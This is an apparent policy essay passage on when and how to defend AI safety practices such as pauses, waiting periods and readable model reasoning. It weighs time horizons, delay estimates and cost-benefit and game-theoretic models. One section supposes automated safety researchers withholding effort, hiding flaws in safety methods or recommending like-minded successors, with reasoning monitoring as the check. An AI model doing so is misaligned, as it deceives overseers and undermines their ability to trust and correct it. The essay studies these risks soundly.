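Ord argues for working late because people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade on a distant threat may find that it was the wrong threat, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

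Some work benefits from an early start. Changing course is more valuable the sooner it happens. Training people or improving an organisation brings benefits in every year that follows. The results of recruiting and fundraising can grow over time, and Ord suggested that one early hour of building a movement might yield a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has what he called serial depth, meaning that each stage must be complete before the next begins, so adding people cannot fit it all into the final year. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most.

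Ord made these rough estimates when surveyed experts put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. With only a year or two, recruitment has little time to multiply and the dangerous systems are much easier to identify, so his reasoning now favours direct work. But a defender need not bet everything on the short forecast. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can pin down when AI will transform the world and that people should plan their combined work around that uncertainty. Some slow projects are still worth doing, but they suit practices that are expected to last a long time.

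A stronger version of the argument for late work is that safety research should wait until dangerous AI is close, because researchers could then study the systems that worry them, with better tools. Grace (2022) lists this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* among the reasons people gave her for not slowing AI down. If this is right, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they can, then stop and do the safety work. A month gained before that point is worth little.

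This plan relies on someone recognising when AI is about to become dangerous and being able to stop then. It also leaves no time for research whose steps must be done in sequence, and Ord himself allowed that some early technical work is needed to learn which problems are real. Even if the last months before dangerous AI are worth the most, a practice has to survive the earlier months to still be in force by then. Grace criticises treating any delay that cannot last forever as "essentially zero time". A few months may be worth a lot or very little, depending on what people do with them.

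Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, wrote an essay in a personal capacity about the ability to stop. He calls deliberately slowing or steering AI development "capability restraint". He argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios developers will not have enough time unless they slow down. Nobody yet knows whether we are in one of those scenarios, so Carlsmith separates having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", from deciding to use it. He finds the case for having the option quite strong. Someone can accept that case while doubting that a slowdown is needed now.

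If the tools for slowing AI development take a long time to build, building them has to come first. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress and that the American government should support an international effort to develop them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks, however, that the government could make American companies slow down today with almost no further preparation. If so, a domestic slowdown depends mainly on political will. Checking that rival countries are also slowing down would be harder.

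A company's procedure for halting a training run is a small brake of this kind. Maintaining it, with thresholds, tests and people who have the authority to stop a run, has some value even in a year when nobody uses it.

Carlsmith also explains why a high level of risk does not by itself justify delay. He draws on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend lives, some people die without that chance during each year of delay, so delay is justified only if the risk falls fast enough in the meantime. Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at 0.75 per cent a year for individuals and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1 per cent a year. On those figures, another year of delay is justified if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1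 percentage points. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

That calculation assumes that everyone obeys the slowdown and that it ends when it should. Carlsmith warns that real attempts could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. But his test still applies to a delay of any size. If nobody is using the time to reduce the risk, even a grave danger is not a reason to delay further.

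### Calendar time and capability time

Calendar time is the number of days that pass, and capability time is how far AI advances in those days. Legislatures, hiring and most human research need calendar time, but the danger grows with capability, so a plan that seems to allow plenty of months can still finish too late if AI advances quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had reported a doubling about every seven months for 2019 to 2025. Horizons grow a little over threefold in a year at the older rate and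 about tenfold at the newer one.

Suppose a replacement must be ready before models can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours, half the time. The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Reaching 160 hours would take a little over two and a half doublings, or 18 months at the older rate and about nine at the newer one.

The rate is fairly solid, but the starting point is less so. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date in the example by about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute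 tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth was therefore easier to achieve. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, though, equal multiples did correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty.

It is more doubtful whether the trend describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the ones the companies observed. At METR's rate of growth, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. A defender worried about what models can do in messy workplaces may therefore have more time than the benchmark implies, but one worried about hacking should not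 count on extra time, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

Anthropic's recent delay shows how different the two kinds of time can be. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

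Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported in December that the AI Futures Project's model put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, in which METR's horizons grow by less than 2 per cent. If all work at the frontier had stopped for six weeks, the delay would have been six weeks, in which the horizons grow by about 30 per cent.

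Most of the gap comes from the assumption that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the postponed run can then use the better methods. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". The computers reserved for the run may also stay in use. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might use the time and computing power for later stages of training on models it had already pretrained. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

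The delay also happens only once. Amodei proposed a different measure, a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A waiting period applies to each new model, so it repeatedly interrupts the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

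| Measure | Event postponed | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
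| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. All of these figures also depend on a forecast of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace a company's whole human research staff in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR was very uncertain about that estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

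The same six-week delay can be well worth defending for one purpose and nearly useless for another. It gives Anthropic's security staff six weeks to protect the next model before it exists, and that work takes calendar time. It gives a legislature that has to act before dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days.

Many safety practices do not slow AI. A developer can keep its models' reasoning readable and still train at full speed. Defending this practice gives people more months in which they can read that reasoning. Those months become more valuable as models become more dangerous, but each also brings more progress that a replacement practice must keep up with.

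### Holding on until AI can do the research

One participant in the 2025 discussion wanted readable reasoning to last until AI could do much of the safety research. This is an attractive purpose for a delay because it has a natural end point and because, as Carlsmith argues, human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow. It could also avoid the problem of capability time, since the same advances that bring the danger closer would speed up that research.

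AI models may not speed up all research equally. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Much safety research needs judgement about which question to ask and whether an experiment answers it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It also reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Designing such tests is close to the work an automated safety researcher would have to do.

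Weak judgement in AI might hold back dangerous capabilities too. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether a measured gain reflects real value. This one assumption moved the predicted date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, far more than any of the measures in the table. Slower progress would give people longer to do the research themselves, but they would also wait longer for AI to do it well.

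Automated safety researchers would have to be capable, and people would also have to trust their results. A model with aims of its own could hold back effort, hide a flaw in a safety method, or recommend a successor that shares those aims. Carlsmith accepts that automated safety researchers must be safe, and considers making them safe one of the most valuable uses of any time gained. At a minimum, people would want a record of good work on problems with known answers, independent checks on new results, and some way to notice sabotage.

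One way to notice sabotage today is to read the model's reasoning. If the AI's research is meant to find a replacement for readable reasoning, developers cannot safely drop the practice as soon as models become capable of safety research, because they would lose one of their main grounds for trusting that research. They need to keep reasoning readable until the models have produced another safeguard and people have tested it without relying on the models' word. The plan should therefore extend to some months after AI becomes able to do the research.

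Someone also has to assign the AI to safety research. A company with thousands of capable automated researchers could put nearly all of them to work on better models. A defender inside a laboratory who is waiting for automated research should seek a commitment on what share of the computing power will go to safety, and treat the lack of one as a sign that nobody is really working on the replacement.

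Even those who want to slow down disagree about how much time this work needs. Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help, and thinks many years of slowdown are needed. If Lifland is right, keeping a practice until the first automated researchers arrive lets work on the problem start with better tools, but the practice or some fallback will have to last long after they arrive.

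### When the replacement is late

Legislators can delay a law's requirements even after passing it and setting a date. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It sets requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

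The first group of duties was delayed by 16 months. Anyone who had planned at the start of 2026 to hold a practice for seven months, until those duties applied, would now have to hold it for 23. If the chance of abandonment is 4 per cent each month, the chance of lasting that long falls from 75 per cent to 39 per cent. The delay shows that a date in an enacted law can move by more than a year, although these duties would not have replaced readable reasoning or a promise to pause, since they mostly concern how organisations use AI in sensitive settings.

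One cause was a form of serial depth, because companies needed detailed technical standards to show that they complied, and the standards were late. The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, so the problem was visible more than eight months before the deadline. A defender who had been tracking the standards could have revised the plan then. For a replacement that depends on research, the early signs might be that nobody has run a test on the newest model, or that a team has lost its computing budget.

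Expected dates for the danger can also move. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, everyone who wrote the group's update thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Within about four months, European legislators had delayed a set of safeguards by more than a year, while a prominent group of forecasters had come to expect the danger sooner.

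A law can also be delayed for the same reason that a practice is abandoned. The Digital Omnibus was part of a drive to simplify European rules and make companies more competitive, and competition is also the main reason developers drop voluntary safeguards. A defender who treats the date the law takes effect and the date the practice ends as unrelated will probably be too optimistic, because the law is most likely to be late when the practice is hardest to keep.

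## Comparing the gain with the cost

A defender who has identified a replacement and checked when it should be ready may still be wasting effort, because the same staff, money and influence might do more good elsewhere. Some people say that any defence is wasted, since developers will eventually drop the practice.

### "They will drop it anyway"

This argument has three premises: developers will abandon the practice whatever its defenders do; once they have, nobody will be better off because it lasted longer; and people should not make sacrifices for something that makes no difference. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which people seldom state, perhaps because it looks weak once stated. But a practice that exposes a dangerous model in March has done some good even if developers abandon the practice in June.

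The first premise leaves out how long the practice will last. At any constant hazard rate above zero, developers are certain to abandon the practice eventually, but it lasts 100 months on average at a rate of 1 per cent a month and 10 months at 10 per cent. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay about superintelligence, suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", meaning certain to happen within *n* years. With the plain word, people can move from "this will happen eventually" to "so we may as well do it now", which the essay compares to choosing to die today because everyone dies someday.

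The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a similar mistake in a 1975 paper. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises it for students as noticing that a gift to famine relief won't end the famine, and concluding that it won't make a significant difference to anyone. Glover called this a "size illusion", since the gift may still save somebody's life. Defenders of a safety practice make the same mistake when they conclude that they cannot achieve anything because they cannot save the practice.

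Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, make a much fuller case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They discuss whether people can choose which technologies to develop, and point out that inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas could do the same job, and they expect restraint to fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

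Stopping Bell would barely have delayed the telephone, and persuading one company to keep a safety practice may gain equally little time if a rival is about to drop it and the rest will follow. But few safety practices are so burdensome that dropping them brings an overwhelming advantage. Grace also lists valuable work that people held back for decades, such as human trials of vaccines against strep A, which American regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that delay may be possible and argue separately that it is undesirable, which they would not need to do if inevitability settled the matter.

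Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in his November 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance* that people can easily use some styles of argument to justify whatever they already wanted to do, and he includes claims of inevitability among them. A company that finds a practice expensive, for example, could justify dropping it by claiming that its rivals are about to do so. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, so the company may also have an interest in its conclusion. People with such an interest are sometimes right, but it is a good reason to ask them for a date and a hazard rate.

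### When the argument succeeds

Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, describes a case in which giving up seems reasonable. An asteroid is going to destroy the Earth. People could stop it if they all gathered in Kansas and fired ray guns at it, but nearly everyone will stay at home. Each person who goes delays the end by a thousandth of a second. Budolfson thinks that nobody has a duty to spend one of their last weeks on the trip. His general principle is that people need not make a sacrifice if neither anyone's welfare nor anything else, such as rights, gives them a significant reason to make it.

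Even this verdict can be disputed. A thousandth of a second for each of eight billion people adds up to about 93 days of human life, while the trip to Kansas takes a week. Glover held that people should count a tiny effect as a fraction of the total, never as zero. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred plates, so each bandit takes the equivalent of one villager's lunch. By that reasoning, the trip might be worth making. Budolfson rejects Glover's approach. Defenders of a safety practice usually don't need to settle this dispute, because they hope to gain weeks or months.

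The argument from inevitability succeeds when defending a practice would not prolong it, or would prolong it only for a period in which it protects almost nobody and no replacement is likely to arrive. This would be true, for example, of a campaign to keep a reporting rule for one more month when nobody reads the reports. Even then, the argument doesn't justify a company's breaking a promise early, because other people may have relied on the promise, which is a reason to keep it whatever the effect on the final outcome.

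### A race between two events

Most real cases fall between these extremes, and a small model helps to sort them. Let *h* be the hazard rate and *r* the chance per month that the replacement becomes ready. If both are steady, the chance that one event or the other happens in a short period is proportional to *r* + *h*, and the replacement's share of that chance is *r*. So the chance that the replacement arrives before developers abandon the practice is

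*r* / (*r* + *h*)

and the average wait until one of the two happens is 1/(*r* + *h*) months.

Suppose that *r* is 0.04 and *h* is 0.10. The replacement arrives first 29 per cent of the time. If a defence halves *h* to 0.05, that chance rises to 44 per cent. If the same staff worked on the replacement instead, they would have to double *r* to 0.08 to achieve the same result. Halving *h* and doubling *r* have the same effect because the chance depends only on the ratio of *r* to *h*. For the same reason, if the defence also made legislators so complacent that *r* fell by half, the chance would drop back to 29 per cent.

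A decision also needs values. Let *B* be the value of a successful handover to the replacement, *v* the benefit of each month in which the practice is in force, and *C* what the defenders' time and money would have achieved on unrelated work. Let *K* be the harm from a rebound, a burst of the restrained activity once the restraint ends, which has happened after some restraints in the past. If *p* is the chance that the replacement arrives first, the defence is worth

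*pB* + *v*/(*r* + *h*) − (1 − *p*)*K* − *C*

With *B* = 100, *v* = 1, *K* = 10 and *C* = 5, in arbitrary units, a defence gains 44.4 from the chance of a handover and 11.1 from the months of protection. It loses 5.6 to the risk of a rebound and 5 to its own cost, for a total of 45.0. Doing nothing scores 35.7, assuming that a practice nobody has defended ends without a rebound.

| Option | *h* | *r* | Replacement arrives first | Average wait | Score |
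|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.04 | 29% | 7.1 months | 35.7 |
| Defend the practice | 0.05 | 0.04 | 44% | 11.1 months | 45.0 |
| Speed up the replacement | 0.10 | 0.08 | 44% | 5.6 months | 45.0 |
| Do both, at twice the cost | 0.05 | 0.08 | 62% | 7.7 months | 55.4 |

When *K* is 10, defending the practice and speeding up the replacement are equally good, because the expected harm from a rebound cancels the defence's 5.6 extra months of protection. If *K* is above 10, the effort should go to the replacement, though defending the practice is still better than doing nothing until *K* reaches about 27. The defence would compare even better with doing nothing if an undefended practice could also end in a rebound, as it probably can.

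The result is more sensitive to *r*. If nobody is working on the replacement and *r* is zero, a defence scores 5 and doing nothing scores 10, so the people who call a defence pointless are right unless each month of protection is worth more than 1.5. If the replacement is due in a month on average, doing nothing still scores slightly higher, at 91.8 against 90.7, because the practice will probably last long enough undefended. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows a similar pattern in much more elaborate models, where very fast and very slow progress in safety both favour launching early.

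All of these values are invented, and *B*, *v* and *K* would be hard to measure even in a real case. The model is best used to work out what someone must believe to think the defence worthwhile. With these numbers, they must believe that the defence can halve the hazard rate for less than 14.3 units.

Steady rates are another simplification, because a law with a fixed starting date cannot take effect before then. If the replacement is due in exactly 25 months, the average wait when *r* is 0.04, the practice has a 7 per cent chance of lasting until then without the defence and a 28 per cent chance with it. Both chances are far lower than in the model, but the defence makes a bigger difference.

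AI progress may also raise both rates, because it makes a practice more tempting to drop and may help researchers finish the replacement. If both rates double, the chances stay at 29 and 44 per cent, but the practice protects people for half as long, and the defence's lead over doing nothing falls from 9.3 to 7.3. If only the hazard rate doubles, the lead falls to 2.7. A defender who counts on AI to speed up the replacement should therefore look for evidence that it is doing so.

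### What else the effort could buy

The single number *C* combines several costs that fall on different people. Staff time is often the scarcest resource. An engineer who maintains a tool for reading models' reasoning cannot spend the same week building its successor, and a small policy team may be able to follow only one bill at a time. The right comparison is with the best work these people would otherwise have done, which may be much less valuable than the best work anyone can imagine them doing. Money is easier to move, but some of the expense comes as computing power or lost performance, such as whatever a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable.

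Political influence is harder to measure and easier to waste. An official who has forced through one unpopular rule may not be able to force through another. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes one way that campaigns for a pause can backfire: people ignore a warning, no catastrophe follows, and they trust the next warning less. A defender should weigh that loss of trust against the benefit of the practice, particularly when the practice protects against something that will probably not happen soon.

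A careful developer's largest loss may be its position in the market. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that fell six weeks behind would lose half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese companies. It could lose more time against its competitors than the world gains, because they keep working while it waits.

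Some of this is only a private loss. The public loses little if customers move from one careful company to another, but a move to a careless one leaves the careful company with less revenue for safety research and less influence over what others do. Anyone judging the defence from the public's point of view should count those losses.

### The benefits that people wait for

A practice that slows AI also delays whatever good AI would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that safe superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, then launching immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching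 as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

The figure is startling partly because it comes from a crude choice that leaves out waiting for safety to improve. When Bostrom adds that option, some delay is often best, typically less than ten years. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. The argument for late safety work leads to a similar conclusion. A defender who accepts this should put more effort into practices that will still be in force at that point than into those that mainly slow development today.

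The same arithmetic applies to small delays. If superintelligence would end all those deaths at once, 510,000 people would die because of a three-day delay, the longest in the range that Lifland reported for Anthropic's postponed training run. Those people make up about 0.006 per cent of the world's population, so the delay would, on average, save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.006 percentage points. Nobody knows whether the extra work on security and alignment lowers the risk by that much, but the threshold is low. The figure of 510,000 is also too high, since new treatments need trials and factories, and superintelligence might not prevent every death.

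If future generations count as well as people alive today, extinction is a far greater loss and longer delays are easier to justify. Some critics of delay think this argument is weaker than it seems, because AI systems that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation. Nobody has much evidence about whether those systems would have better or worse values than people do. The critics conclude that delay has no better claim than acceleration to be the default, and that its clearest effect is to make people alive today wait longer for cures. In their view, those who favour delay are mostly expressing a preference for their own species.

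One reply is that waiting keeps more options open. Developers who wait a year can still go ahead, using whatever they have learnt, but losing control of a powerful system may be irreversible. The critics can fairly answer that deaths during that year are irreversible too, so waiting is justified only by what people learn or fix in the time, which was Carlsmith's point. The claim of complete ignorance is less convincing. People can study the systems they are building, and a system that killed or overpowered its makers would already have shown something about its values. Most people would also object to their own deaths or their children's without any theory about species, and the critics agree that extinction would be terrible for those alive at the time. Their case for speed, as far as it concerns people alive today, therefore depends on the risk being low.

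The critics are right that delay is not good by default, and a defence that slows AI without a stated purpose should be rejected. But their objection does not apply to a practice that does not change the speed of development, such as keeping models' reasoning readable.

### Laboratory, regulator, campaigner

Grace complains that people discuss what "we" should do about AI without saying who "we" are. The complaint applies here because defending the same practice can be worthwhile for one person and a waste of effort for another.

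A company can lower its own hazard rate more directly than anyone else can, but it often can't lower other companies' rates. Suppose that five companies each contribute 2 percentage points to a hazard rate of 10 per cent, and that the practice works only while all five keep it. If one company makes its own commitment unbreakable, the rate falls to 8 per cent, and the chance that the replacement arrives before the practice is abandoned rises from 29 to 33 per cent. With the values used above, that is worth about 6 units before subtracting any costs, so the company shouldn't give up much of its market position for it. The company has more reason to defend a practice that protects people from its own models, since that practice keeps working after the other companies abandon it.

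The company's best choice also depends on what its rivals do. In one of Grace's simple games, two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. A player who builds loses 1. If either builds, there is also a 50 per cent chance that both lose 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. Each player does best by matching the other's choice. If the rival holds back, the expected result is 0 for holding back and −1 for building, and if the rival builds, it is −6 for building and −10 for holding back. A company in a game like this should keep a practice while its rivals do and put effort into reassuring them. On the moral question, Budolfson similarly treats refusing to cooperate as free-riding when most others cooperate, but as merely declining to be a "sucker" when nearly everyone else has refused.

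In another of Grace's models, a developer should put everything into safety even if its rival puts everything into speed. Doing so reduces the developer's chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero, but it is still the best choice because half of the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival, who is then less likely to cause a disaster. Grace doubts that these models are very good. But the example suggests that a laboratory should be more willing to fall behind for a practice that produces methods others can use than for one whose benefits stay inside the company.

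A company that can't sustain a practice alone can still support a rule that would bind its competitors as well, even while it is giving up the practice. Budolfson imagines a crowd caught in a stampede, in which anyone who stops running will die. Each person holds a button, and the stampede will end safely once more than half of them have pressed it. People in the crowd don't have to stop running, but they should all press the button. Supporting the rule is the company's equivalent of pressing the button.

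A regulator can build that button. A rule that covers every company removes most of the competitive disadvantage of keeping the practice, so the regulator can largely ignore complaints about lost market share, except where business would move to careless developers or to countries outside the rule. The regulator may also be able to affect both rates, by requiring companies to report when they drop the practice and by drafting the law that will replace it. If it has enough staff for only one of these, drafting the law is usually the better choice, because companies can maintain the practice themselves but cannot legislate. A regulator also answers to patients waiting for treatments, so it has to count delayed benefits that a laboratory or a campaign might leave out.

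Campaigners control neither rate directly and their main resource is influence, so small changes matter more to them than dramatic ones. If the hazard rate is 10 per cent a month and the replacement rate is 4 per cent, lowering the hazard rate by one percentage point raises the chance of a handover from 29 to 31 per cent. Raising the replacement rate by one point instead lifts that chance to 33 per cent. If both changes take about the same amount of influence, a campaign that cares mainly about the handover should work on the replacement first and save its influence over the practice for moments when a company is close to dropping it. The order reverses once the replacement is more likely than abandonment in any given month.

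A failed defence may also bring some gain. Bostrom allows that unsuccessful calls for a pause could increase funding for safety work, because funding is a more acceptable alternative. If that money goes to the replacement, the campaign has raised *r* without saving the practice. Campaigners should count this gain only if they can say who would provide the money and what it would pay for, since they could claim that almost any lost campaign raised awareness.

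## Conducting the defence and planning the retreat

Most safety practices come in several versions, so the defenders should first decide which one to defend. A good version places little burden on companies, so they gain little by dropping it, and it lets outsiders see a breach soon after it happens. For example, anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish the results of four named tests at least ten days before each release, whereas nobody can say when it has broken a promise to test models "thoroughly" before release.

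Many practices take place inside a company, where outsiders cannot see them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify its safety practices from within. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff, and considers them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development.

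### Perplexity as a line

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that looked unusually easy to check. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

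The proposal is an if-then commitment in which each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* took up the idea and called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the proposal ties each limit to a safeguard, but someone other than the developer does need to decide when the limits may move.

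Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that loss does not measure.

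OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed the reasoning models that account for most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the capability of freely downloadable models with the same perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

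A company might also game the measure. Scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so they are hard to compare between companies. A company that wants to stay within the limit has to make its model look worse, which is much easier than making it look better. It could, for example, leave material resembling the test out of the training data.

Perplexity therefore seems more useful as one of several published measures than as the line itself. Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give it. Having outside evaluators test the finished model on material the developer has not seen would cover much of what perplexity misses. Defenders can check any proposed line the same way, by asking how a developer could comply with it while removing the protection.

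### Getting rivals to hold the same line

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve along with the criticism. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, a rival had matched it without a contract. It is easier to get rivals to match a disclosure than a burdensome restraint, but defenders of a restraint can also start by making the danger of dropping it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A company that privately fears the consequences of dropping a practice may still drop it if it thinks its rivals are not worried.

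A joint public statement helps to correct that. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist were among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so each company could see that senior people at the others had acknowledged the problem. Incidents can have the same effect faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Defenders of a particular practice need something more specific than a statement about AI in general, such as a published account of which safeguard caught an incident, or would have caught it.

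Whether common knowledge is enough depends on the companies' incentives. In Grace's game, each player does best by matching the other, so a company that is sure its rivals will hold back wants to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by dropping the practice even if it is sure everyone else will keep it.

Suppose that two companies each choose whether to keep a practice. If both keep it, each gets 3, and if both drop it, each gets 1. If only one drops it, that company gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, dropping it is better whatever the other company does. Now suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that each company keeps the practice until the other drops it, then drops it permanently. Keeping it is worth

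3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and dropping it at once is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping it is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one half.

This assumes that each company sees a breach immediately. If a breach stays hidden for *k* rounds, the company that dropped the practice collects 5 in each round, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ ½, which means there must be at least an even chance that the contest will still be going when the breach is discovered. If the contest has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, cooperation can survive a six-month delay in detection but not a seven-month one. It is therefore worth making breaches easier to detect, even if the practice has to be a little less strict.

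Real companies should not copy the permanent retaliation, because a single mistake would end the practice for good and the retaliation would harm the public. They can instead publicize the violation or exclude the offender from shared research, and its customers can leave.

Cooperation also depends on the companies not knowing which round is the last. In a known last round, neither company can lose anything later, so both drop the practice. Since they will do that whatever happens in the round before, they have no reason to keep the practice in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If there is always a good enough chance of another round, this reasoning can't begin, because no round is known to be the last.

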